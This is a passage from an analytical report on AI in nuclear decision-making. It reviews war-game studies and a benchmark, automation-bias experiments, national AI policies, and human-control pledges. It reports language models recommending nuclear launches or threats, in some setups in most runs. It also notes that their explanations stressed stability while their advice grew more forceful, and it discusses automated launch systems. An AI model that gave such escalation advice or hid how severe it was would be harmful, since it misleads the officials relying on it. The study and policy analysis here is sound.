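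*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a scenario designed to make launching the winning move. Only one country had nuclear weapons, the other could not retaliate, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent scripted the first nine rounds, in which tension rose, and each model decided only the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6, working in English, recommended a launch in 90 percent of runs when its side was losing, but never when the sides were level or its own was ahead. GPT-5.2 recommended one every time, even when its side was winning.

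The language of the prompt strongly affected some models. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. With the English prompt, telling it to write all its reasoning in English raised the launch rate to 93 percent, while telling it to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37 percent. The military situation was identical throughout, so the differences came from the prompt's language and the reasoning instructions, which a planner might not think to report.

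Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with students who had played the same crises, including one over Taiwan and one over Greenland, in university courses. The models picked the same action as the students between 25 and 54 percent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 percent in the second. Every model chose more severe actions in the second round, but the explanations still emphasized stability and cooperation, so someone who read only the explanations could easily miss how forceful the advice had become.

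Payne expected newer versions to soon replace the models he tested, and he has published his code. Touchent and others have since tested some newer models, but in different games, so their results can't show how his tournament would turn out today.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test so far, a set of multiple-choice questions that researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI released in August 2026. The questions are based on 151 scenarios by specialists in international relations. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis, and 25 each concern arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to stop another country from building them. The researchers varied the country that the model was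 advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, which gave 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt to eight models five times, shuffling the answers each time, and collected about 380,000 responses.

On escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of nuclear answers ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 percent for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

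A model's behaviour in one area was a poor guide to its behaviour in another. GLM and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to cooperate on arms control about 70 percent of the time, but Gemini was the model most likely to recommend no escalation in a crisis. Nearly every response from every model advised against building nuclear weapons.

The models were also inconsistent. When given the same escalation prompt five times, they gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. On 24 percent of these prompts, and 42 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked such a model once would see a single answer with a rationale and no sign that the next run might reverse it.

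The models' choices depended more on which country they were advising than on added pressure. They chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea and in about 10 percent when advising the United States. Telling them that the state's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as an option changed the rate by at most about 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of the differences between countries may reflect real doctrine, and many answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But they can't tell how much comes from doctrine rather than from the way the training text portrays each country, which matters to a planner who wants to use a model to predict a rival.

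The benchmark has no expert answers, so it can show that models differ but not which is right. Its fixed list of options also omits some actions that real governments take. When the team added "None of the above" to a small sample, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control responses, and all 14 proposed some form of conditional cooperation.

Three of these studies gave GPT-5.2 the option of using nuclear weapons, so comparing its results across them gives some idea of how much the results depend on the test.

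| Test | What the percentage measures | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues, escalation questions | Answers recommending nuclear use | Under 2% |
| Payne, no deadline | Games in which it reached tactical use | 17% |
| Payne, with a deadline | Games in which it reached tactical use | 100% |
| Touchent, in English | Decisions to launch | 100% |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because a game offers many chances to use a nuclear weapon and a single question offers only one. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 32 decisions for the two sides. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 48 percent of games would include at least one use. For that share to reach 95 percent, the chance per decision would have to be about 9 percent. The length of the games therefore explains part of the gap. The rules, the scenarios and how the players reacted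 to each other must explain the rest.

### Why six wins in ten runs is not a 60 percent chance

Suppose a planning staff runs a crisis game ten times and reports that a first strike won in six. That estimate is very imprecise, with a standard 95 percent confidence interval of about 26 to 88 percent. The staff could easily make it more precise by running the game a thousand times. If the strike won 600 times, the interval would shrink to between 57 and 63 percent.

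The extra runs only give the staff a more precise measure of how this model behaves with this prompt and this scoring. Weather forecasters also run a simulation many times and count how often it rains, but they can check and correct those counts using records of thousands of real days. Nobody has a similar record of nuclear wars for correcting a war game. The runs also all come from one model with the same training, so if it is wrong about how the rival's leaders think, it will probably be wrong in all thousand.

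The choice of scenarios can determine a simulation's result. A first strike might win in 90 percent of runs when the rival's missiles are in their garrisons and in 10 percent when they have dispersed. A staff that sets five-eighths of its runs in the first situation would then report a 60 percent success rate, while a staff that used the same software and weapons but set only one-eighth there would report 20 percent. A staff that gives a president only the percentage hides the choice of scenarios behind it. The 2006 model of an American strike on Russia also depended on its assumption about surprise, but Lieber and Press stated that assumption openly, so readers could dispute it.

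What the results can justify also depends on how a game defines winning. In Payne's game a side wins by gaining territory, so a government could win even after nuclear strikes on its own soil. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models on military decisions, warns that scoring plans by enemy casualties or ground gained can reproduce old mistakes about wars of attrition. For a nuclear strike, a score that ignored the attacker's own losses would be worse than having no score.

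Even a perfect estimate of whether a strike would work would not justify pre-emption, because it would not show whether the rival was going to attack. The win rate in a war game helps to estimate how much a state would lose by striking, and so helps to set the threshold for striking first.

A planner might also use the simulation to estimate the chance of an attack, by having a language model play the rival and counting how often it attacks first. Suppose it does so in one run out of a hundred, and the staff treats this as a 1 percent chance of attack. With the warning system described earlier, that one odd run in a hundred would raise the estimated chance that the next alarm is real from about 1 percent, as in calm times, to about 91 percent.

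These games can still be useful. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, argues that AI could help planners understand how a crisis might escalate, while people keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. A simulation can help planners in this way without producing any probabilities. If a game reveals a route to war that nobody had considered, analysts can look for other evidence that it is plausible. They can also change one assumption at a time and see whether the recommendation stays the same. A recommendation that changes when they remove a deadline, or ask for the reasoning in Japanese, is a poor basis for any decision.

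### Whether people defer to machine advice

A misleading simulation does harm only if someone believes it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how readily people rely on AI advice, using a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, and some received advice from a human or an AI system before they could change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. This suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make officers more trusting of it. But the participants were ordinary members of the public doing a low-stakes task, so the results may not apply to a general reading a strike recommendation.

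Schwartz and Horowitz ran a different experiment on how people see a rival's automation. According to Payne, it found that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because human control is weaker. Leaders who believe this have a reason to automate other than getting better advice.

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could amplify leaders' blind spots, overwhelm them with information and speed up escalation. This is plausible, but the language-model studies cannot confirm it because they record what the models recommended, not how people acted on the advice. Jensen and colleagues call for experiments with people and models working together. Until someone runs them with experienced officers, nobody knows whether a recommendation to threaten nuclear use would persuade a commander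 or make the commander distrust the software.

### Human players facing a rival's unknown AI

In 2023 CSIS tested how uncertainty about a rival's AI affects human decisions. *Algorithmic Stability* describes games with 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security. They played Green State, which had promised to defend a small ally, Orange State, against its rival, Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and could retaliate after a first strike. The organisers randomly split the players into two groups that differed only in what they knew about Purple's AI. One group received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its military and government, while the other knew that Purple had such systems but not what they could do.

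Purple's moves followed a script that escalated in each of three rounds, but the players didn't know this. Purple began with a crisis over disputed waters, then struck Orange's bases, and finally attacked Green's early-warning radars, intelligence satellites and bomber airfields with conventional weapons. Players chose responses from a menu, said which part of Purple's military network they would attack, and rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

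Players who knew about Purple's AI did not differ significantly from those who did not know in how they handled the initial crisis, what they targeted or how they rated the nuclear risk. Most players in both groups combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure. The only significant difference came in the third round, when players who knew about the AI favoured limited strikes that left room to end the fighting, while the others chose a harder conventional response, which they called "escalating to de-escalate".

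The games are too small to support CSIS's conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. If 40 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other would make a given choice, a comparison with 29 players would miss the difference about four times in five. The significant result is also doubtful because it was one of six comparisons, and six independent tests at the usual threshold have about a one in four chance of producing at least one false positive. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more players and a wider range of them.

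The discussions among the players are still useful. Those who lacked information about Purple's AI wanted more reconnaissance to find out how it worked, but worried that Purple's software might mistake this for preparation to attack. This worry is an example of the security dilemma. Some players also feared that cutting Purple's communications would deprive its algorithms of new data and make their advice worse. Several thought that a shared understanding of each side's AI would make the crisis more stable. That is an argument for openness between rivals, although these games cannot show that openness would work.

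### Military use and the argument for striking first

Armed forces are experimenting with this technology, but the public record shows little about how they use the results. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), which covered Payne's study, also reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had agreed to let the US military use its Grok model in classified systems. CSIS describes a series of American exercises, the Global Information Dominance Experiments, that link military commands and test AI-supported networks in a simulated crisis. Researchers have also built planning tools such as COA-GPT, which uses GPT-4 Turbo to draft possible courses of action. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) lists work with AI in war games at the US Marine Corps University and in NATO games about the Arctic.

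Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China said a system built on DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. This shows that Chinese researchers are working on such systems, but not that commanders rely on them. Assessing scenarios quickly also does not protect against a bad assumption, because all 10,000 could share it.

None of these works cites a case in which an official used a language model's war game to argue for a nuclear first strike. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, since anyone making that argument would make it in secret. The closest known precedent is the KGB's VRYAN model, and investigators found no sign that anyone had connected it to military plans.

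A rival may worry about such an argument anyway. Foreign analysts can read that three American models reached the level of nuclear use in 95 percent of Payne's games, and that the US military has access to similar models. But they can't see what prompts American planners write, how those planners score a win, or whether anyone senior pays attention to the results. The United States would have the same difficulty judging a Chinese or Russian simulation.

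## AI in the nuclear forces of the United States, China, Russia and others

Analysts in Moscow or Beijing have to rely mainly on speeches, budgets and news reports to learn how American planners use AI. American analysts studying Russia or China have even less information. The public record shows fairly clearly what governments want AI to do for their nuclear forces, but much less about what they have installed and almost nothing about how well it works.

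### The United States

American early warning already uses semi-automated tools to detect and track possible missile launches. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, thinks AI could improve how the system processes and verifies this information and presents it to leaders. The United States is replacing much of the old equipment, which creates many opportunities to add AI. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office expected the government to spend nearly $80 billion over ten years on modernising nuclear command, communications and early warning, but gave no separate figure for AI.

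General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, made the official case for AI in October 2024, saying it would improve leaders' decisions and help integrate conventional and nuclear forces, but must never make the decisions itself. Two former officials went further in *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview. One of them, Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department, called the slogan "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to be hugely useful for warning and detection. He wants a human to make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but he thought AI would probably make many decisions once a nuclear war had begun, perhaps including some about further nuclear use.

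Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House under President Joe Biden, said AI might help planners by combining intelligence reports faster than staff can, identifying targets that other weapons have already destroyed, and recommending that they leave out targets that matter little to the president's aim. He also said that if intelligence on a mobile missile launcher hidden in a forest is slightly out of date, the United States might need two or three nuclear weapons to be sure of destroying it. A conventional weapon already circling nearby could strike sooner and make those nuclear weapons unnecessary. Vaddi hopes such reductions might eventually allow a smaller arsenal.

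Weapons waiting near a country's launchers are among the greatest threats to them, and an American president might find a conventional weapon of this kind easier to use than a nuclear missile. The United States could rely on such weapons to reduce its nuclear arsenal and still make a rival more afraid of a disarming strike.

Vaddi also imagined a president approving "option 1A", an attack on China's nuclear forces, after which autonomous weapons in the region would find and hit their own targets. He stressed that no American nuclear delivery system works this way and that he was thinking about thirty years ahead. In his example a human still decides to attack, but software selects the targets and the timing. He called the way each military is integrating AI "a well-kept secret".

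### Limited nuclear options and Golden Dome

On 5 August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's senior policy official, previewed a review of American nuclear forces at Strategic Command's annual symposium near Omaha. He said the review would look at "rationally employable, limited options that advantage us" and that could keep escalation under control. According to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), this probably means more types of tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and smaller yields than strategic ones.

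Colby reasoned that a president might refuse to order a massive strike over a regional war, so a rival might not believe the threat of one. Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* reports that he told the symposium he feared a regional war more than a surprise mass attack on the United States. He and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, gave little indication of whether the United States would use the new weapons first or only in response to a nuclear attack.

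A limited nuclear strike makes sense only if the other side is likely to stop fighting afterwards, and planners could easily use an AI war game to predict whether it would. In November 2026 a senior Air Force official said that AI would transform the service's war games (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). Nothing public connects those games to Colby's review, but a suspicious Chinese or Russian analyst might still connect them and would have no way to check.

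Other parts of Colby's speech should have reassured Beijing. He said that because both countries have nuclear weapons, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". This came close to accepting mutual vulnerability, which Washington had long refused to do. NBC News reported that the review would place less emphasis on damage limitation. If so, AI that can find most of a rival's launchers would have a smaller role in American plans. Colby called talks with China "realistic", according to Defense Daily's *Colby*.

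Congress was moving in the other direction. It had already paid to reopen missile tubes on Ohio-class submarines and told the Pentagon to plan for more warheads on land-based missiles. A rival's planners will probably give these steps more weight than the speech, because a later president can drop Colby's policy and still use the reopened tubes.

In January 2025 Trump announced Golden Dome, a plan for a much larger missile defence of the United States. His order asked for interceptors in space and for ways to defeat missiles before launch. The other side would regard an American attack on a missile still on the ground as a first strike. Such an attack would also depend on knowing where the launchers are, which AI tracking is supposed to make easier. In May 2025 Russia and China issued a joint statement that called the plan "deeply destabilizing" and objected in particular to the pre-launch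 element.

The Pentagon can reply that it wants to stop missiles that an enemy is about to fire, but it would have to judge that an attack was imminent, and the rival would have to trust that judgment. A shield would also be most useful against the few missiles that survived an American first strike, as Soviet planners concluded about Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative.

### Russia

Russian officials and military experts have been fairly open about wanting AI to support nuclear decisions. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) quotes a 2021 article by experts at a Defence Ministry research centre. They wrote that officials deciding whether to use strategic nuclear forces needed AI to analyse "the dynamically changing geopolitical and military situation", but should make the final decision themselves.

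Assessing the geopolitical situation is a much broader task than identifying a missile on a radar screen. A program has to estimate what other governments intend, and nobody can check most of those estimates against a known answer. The KGB's VRYAN model had the same weakness. The experts' wish for such a program is not evidence that Russia has built one, and Zatsepina, who studies Russian ideas about deterrence, makes no claim about which systems are in use.

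Most of the other Russian statements are about the armed forces in general. In 2021 President Vladimir Putin called for AI tools to help commanders at all levels make decisions, especially at the tactical level. In December 2022 he told a meeting of military leaders to use AI at every level of decision-making, and in February 2024 he approved a new national AI strategy to 2030. The analyst Samuel Bendett, whom Zatsepina cites, reports that the military is pursuing AI for surveillance, command support and damage assessment, some of it in areas related to nuclear forces. Much of this work is classified. Russian specialists broadly agree that people should keep control of nuclear weapons but still debate whether to automate parts of early warning and command.

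Russia has also gone further than the United States towards putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. Putin announced Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, in 2018, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. The US Air Force chose to keep a crew on its new B-21 bomber. It is not publicly known how far Poseidon could navigate or choose a course of action without human instructions.

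### China

China publishes less about its nuclear forces than the United States or Russia, and much of what outsiders know about its warning system comes from American intelligence. In its December 2025 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon described infrared satellites that can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, with an alert reaching a command centre in three or four minutes. The Pentagon also judged that China was making progress towards "early warning counterstrike", which resembles launch on warning.

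If these figures are right, a missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive would leave Chinese leaders about 26 minutes after the alert. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast that arrives in ten minutes would leave them about six. Software presumably does some of the sorting in a system this fast, but the figures do not show whether it uses machine learning. Chinese military writers have discussed "intelligentised" warfare for years, but this is also better evidence of ambition than of what any particular command post uses.

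In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz (2026) argues that China and Russia might automate their nuclear forces more than the United States because authoritarian leaders often distrust their own soldiers. Software would let these leaders centralise control and reduce the risk that an officer disobeys a launch order, though Horowitz adds that they may at first resist handing any power to a machine. The argument is plausible for both countries, but he offers no direct evidence that either has automated for this reason. If one did, it would lose a safeguard, because an officer who can refuse an order can also question a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did.

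### What the rivals say about one another

According to Zatsepina, Russian leaders present Western work on AI and autonomous weapons as a direct threat to Russia's security and stress the need to catch up. She compares this with the Soviet slogan "catch up and overtake", which helped justify a large military build-up during the Cold War. Bendett finds that Russia already fears falling behind the United States and China. The journalist Ross Andersen, whom Zatsepina also quotes, predicts that any country that puts AI into its command system "will motivate others to follow suit".

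Current and former American officials talk more about accidents and uncertain intentions. In the ChinaTalk interview, McGuire said the United States was worried that Poseidon could cause accidental use or escalation. Perry World House points to continuing uncertainty about why China is expanding its arsenal, a question that Beijing's July 2026 missile test in the Pacific brought back to attention.

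Direct accusations that a rival is preparing a pre-emptive strike with AI are rare, and none of the officials quoted in these works makes one. The closest is the Russian and Chinese complaint about Golden Dome, which concerns interceptors and attacks on missiles before launch, not AI analysis. Governments may keep such suspicions private, since an accusation could reveal what their spies know. The fear of falling behind in AI is well documented publicly, but analysts have mostly inferred the fear that a rival will use AI to justify a first strike.

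The two sides are still likely to misread each other because they mean different things by deterrence. In English, the word mainly means threatening to respond. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back", and Russian writers also use it for active steps to limit an opponent beforehand, including information operations and possibly limited uses of force. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy also aims to keep opponents uncertain about the "scale, time and place" of any retaliation.

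A program trained on Western ideas about deterrence might therefore mistake a Russian step meant as a warning for the start of an attack. The opposite mistake is just as possible. Zatsepina thinks AI would make such errors more likely, because it works quickly and often cannot explain its conclusions. She gives no example of this happening, and human analysts have made the same mistake without AI. A program could also help if analysts trained it on Russian doctrine and used it to challenge their own assumptions.

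### Faster adoption and weaker testing

Faster adoption alone does not amount to a race to the bottom unless governments are also cutting safeguards out of fear of a rival.

In October 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command for the American military. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The new command is a sign of urgency outside the nuclear forces, but the deadlines do not show that anyone has skipped any tests.

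Two earlier decisions are better evidence of weaker review. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a cut of about half in the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office, which checks whether major weapons work before the military relies on them. He presented the cut as a way to remove duplicated work. In his January 2026 AI strategy, he told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI (AI that does not reliably do what its users intend), which is very close to the reasoning behind a race to the bottom.

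Neither decision singled out nuclear warning or command, and there is no public evidence that any nuclear system has skipped a test because of them. But many American command networks carry both conventional and nuclear traffic, so lower standards for ordinary military software could affect nuclear decisions. The public record on Russia and China is too thin to show whether their testing has become weaker or stronger. All three countries want AI in their forces quickly, and the United States has reduced some general checks on military technology, but nobody outside government can tell whether standards for nuclear systems have fallen.

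### The case that militaries will be careful

Horowitz thinks many warnings about AI and nuclear weapons assume that militaries will behave foolishly. Officers want weapons that work, so they have reason to reject a warning program with serious flaws. Leaders also have reason not to hand decisions to a machine, because they want to control escalation themselves. He reports that the difficulty of proving AI reliable has been a major obstacle to its adoption by the American military.

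Horowitz was a Pentagon official responsible for emerging capabilities from 2022 to 2024, so he knows the process well. But he left before Hegseth cut the testing office and issued the new AI strategy. Horowitz allows that cautious officers and hurried political leaders may come into conflict, and these two decisions look like an example.

He also asks when a race to the bottom would be dangerous. If AI improves slowly, militaries will see that it is not ready and won't use it. If it improves very quickly, it may become reliable before they depend on it. The risk is greatest at a pace in between, when a program is impressive enough to deploy but still has serious faults. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly finds that making a technology somewhat safer can lead both sides to use it too soon.

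Perry World House similarly argues that how fast militaries absorb AI matters more than how fast AI improves. A new tool makes little difference until a military changes its training, doctrine and routines, which takes years. Horowitz directs Perry World House, so its view is not independent support for his, but the history of military technology offers some. Union generals in the American Civil War kept muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading and repeating rifles were available, and this probably hurt their army's performance.

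Slow adoption of AI also has risks. Commercial AI now improves within months, so a military that takes three years to approve a program may be using one with faults that researchers found long ago. A rival is also likely to judge that military by the newest commercial models and overestimate what the military's nuclear forces can do.

### When trust and reliability come apart

In Horowitz's model, people's trust in a new technology goes through three stages. At first they trust it more than it deserves, which leads to automation bias. Accidents and disappointments then lower their trust while engineers keep improving the technology, until people trust it less than they should. He calls this the trust gap. With experience, their trust comes to match the technology's actual reliability, a stage he calls calibration.

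In nuclear warning, officers who trust a program too much may believe a false alarm, while those who trust it too little may ignore its correct report that another system's alarm is false. An experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, which Horowitz cites, shows how people can trust a machine too much even when it only gives advice. People monitoring a display with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it had not pointed out, and followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

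Horowitz thinks a small trust gap might be useful in missile warning, because a slightly sceptical officer is less likely to accept a false alarm. Training should also help, especially if operators learn how a particular program fails. He calls his model notional and accepts that there is not yet enough evidence to settle how AI will affect nuclear stability.

Calibration is also harder in nuclear warning than in most other work. If a program runs for 1,000 ordinary days without a false alarm, officers can be 95 percent confident that its false-alarm rate on such days is below about 0.3 percent. But they have no experience of how well it would detect a real attack, because there has not been one. They also know little about how it would behave in a crisis, when both sides are moving their forces in unusual ways. A long record without false alarms could build the kind of trust that Horowitz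 worries about.

Horowitz expects a country's choices to depend mainly on its confidence in its second-strike capability. The United States has submarines that would probably survive an attack, so it has little reason to rely on software of uncertain reliability. Russia may rely more on nuclear weapons because it considers its conventional forces weaker, which could explain its interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. He thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may find automation even more tempting because they have more reason to fear a disarming strike.

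If Horowitz is right, militaries will be most careful with AI where an attack on them is least likely to succeed. That caution could disappear if a government came to believe that a rival's AI could track its submarines or launchers. It would then lose confidence in its ability to retaliate, and that confidence is the main reason Horowitz gives for going slowly.

### Automating a threat to make it believable

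A government might also automate nuclear launch decisions to frighten its opponents. A threat to use nuclear weapons is often hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. The threat may become more believable if a leader has handed the decision to a machine that would launch despite the risk of retaliation. The classic comparison is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

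Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this idea with British participants. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Participants first read a vague version of the warning, then one of two explicit threats to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In that version, British and American intelligence had also confirmed that the system was switched on.

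The first study had 800 members of the public. Taken together, the two explicit threats had a clear effect.

| Share of participants who ... | After the vague threat | After an explicit nuclear threat |
|---|---|---|
| thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 35% | 56% |
| supported crossing the line to defend Estonia | 54% | 45% |

Participants also found the automated threat more believable than the one that left the decision to Putin, and on average put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher after reading it. The share who expected nuclear use rose by 21 points after an explicit threat, but support for defending Estonia with missiles and aircraft fell by only nine points.

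Schwartz and Horowitz then repeated the experiment with about 1,060 members of the public and later with 117 British members of Parliament, making the test harder by removing the sentence that told participants a computer would make the final decision. All three studies gave some evidence that automation makes a threat more credible or more effective, but the results were not fully consistent. Members of the public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the members of Parliament did not, which is worrying if real leaders share their view.

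The experiment probably overstates how strong the threat would be in practice. Participants knew that the system was on, but a real government could not see whether its rival had connected the software to the missiles or kept a way to switch it off. A survey cannot reproduce the pressure on a prime minister in a crisis. The threat also had drawbacks for Russia, because it made the public see Russia as more dangerous and increased support for higher military spending.

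The largest drawback of an automatic system is that it can launch by mistake. If its sensors had a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of it firing a nuclear weapon within 30 days would be about 3 percent, even if NATO stayed out of Estonia. At 1 percent a day, the chance would be 26 percent. A leader who understood these numbers would have a strong reason to pretend to automate while secretly keeping control, and a rival who expected such a bluff would find the threat less convincing.

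Horowitz has helped to develop both the argument that leaders who value control should avoid automating a nuclear launch and the argument that leaders who want to coerce an opponent may gain from appearing to give up control. He and Schwartz state that they do not recommend this tactic. North Korea has already made a similar threat. Under a law passed in September 2022, it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Officers could carry out such a strike without any AI, so the law does not prove that North Korea has an automated launch system, but it shows why a vulnerable government might want one.

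### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan have far less warning time than the three largest nuclear powers. They fought in May 2025, after India blamed Pakistan for an April attack that killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India began striking targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and both sides used drones and missiles before agreeing to stop on 10 May.

The claim that Indian autonomous weapons struck nuclear-related sites seems to combine two parts of the fighting. India used loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) mainly against Pakistani air defences. On 10 May it also fired missiles at air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. A missile that steers itself to a target people have chosen is not autonomous in the sense that matters here.

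Perry World House, citing Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), describes Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. This is not evidence that autonomous weapons hit nuclear sites. Rumours spread that India had bombed a suspected nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, but the Indian air force denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said no nuclear facility in Pakistan had released radiation.

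The conflict is alarming even without autonomous weapons. Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess the missile heading for Nur Khan. In that time, AI could probably identify the type of missile and predict where it would land. But a radar track does not show whether a warhead is nuclear, so any answer from the software on that question would be a guess based on what Pakistan already believed about India's intentions.

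Pakistan could respond by moving important command posts away from air bases, or by making sure its forces could retaliate after losing a command post. Either would give its leaders more time. Automating the response would be quicker, and might appeal to a government that fears losing its command system in the first minute. But the next missile to land near a nuclear headquarters could then start a nuclear war before anyone knew whether its warhead was conventional.

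## The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including India and Pakistan, have said publicly that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons or of the decision to use them. If Pakistan keeps its promise, it will not make up for its lack of warning time by letting a machine decide to launch. But the governments' wording varies, and most of it would still allow AI to produce nearly all the information a leader has when deciding.

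### What each government has promised

In January 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise the US government, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Britain made a similar promise in June 2022 and encouraged other nuclear states to do the same. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the main statements.

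| Who and when | Key wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, whatever use Britain makes of AI | The weapons as a whole |
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Advice before the decision and action after it |
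| United States, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for the same critical actions | Advice and action, for decisions to start and to end nuclear use |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| US Congress, section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 | AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear use | Action after the decision |
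| Pakistan, reply to a December 2024 UN resolution | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |
| China, white paper of November 2025 | People should "take the ultimate responsibility", with "all relevant weapons systems" under human control | Weapons in general |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions, of an unstated kind |
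| Russia, national report of 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | The whole field, but no particular step |
| United States, national report of May 2026 | A human "in the loop", in all cases, for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Advice and action, for decisions to start or end nuclear use |

The Russian wording is an unofficial machine translation, so its finer distinctions may not be reliable. Russia and the United States wrote their 2026 reports for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty that recognises only the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain as nuclear-weapon states. France's report to the same conference referred to the 2022 promise.

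India's promise has been reported in two versions. *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) quotes India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, telling the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". This version is about launching weapons. The version in the table, about decisions "regarding" nuclear weapons, could also cover when to move warheads out of storage or raise alert levels. Those decisions might matter more in the early days of a crisis with Pakistan.

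The Arms Control Association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea. Israel does not publicly acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise how it will control them. North Korea's 2022 law, with its threat of an automatic nuclear strike, seems like the opposite of a pledge. Both countries later voted against a UN resolution on the subject, but their statements before the vote were about other drafts. Israel complained about resolutions on the Middle East and the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and North Korea about demands that it disarm.

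### Why "informing and executing" covers more than "the decision"

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France also covers "informing" and "executing" that decision. Informing includes the satellites, radar operators, intelligence summaries and lists of options that shape what a president believes. Executing includes the order that follows the decision and the crews and weapons that carry it out.

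| Hypothetical system | Human control over the decision to use | Human control over informing and executing |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors trigger a launch and no person has a say | Violated | Violated |
| Software judges a warning to be real and alerts the president, with no officer reviewing it | Respected | Violated |
| The president approves an attack, and software then picks the targets and the timing | Respected | Violated |
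| Officers approve a program's warning and its ranked options without seeing the sensor data | Respected | Probably respected |

A system in which software picks the targets resembles what Pranay Vaddi, a former White House official, imagined in the distant future for an attack on China's nuclear forces. A government could build such a system and still truthfully say that a human had decided to use nuclear weapons.

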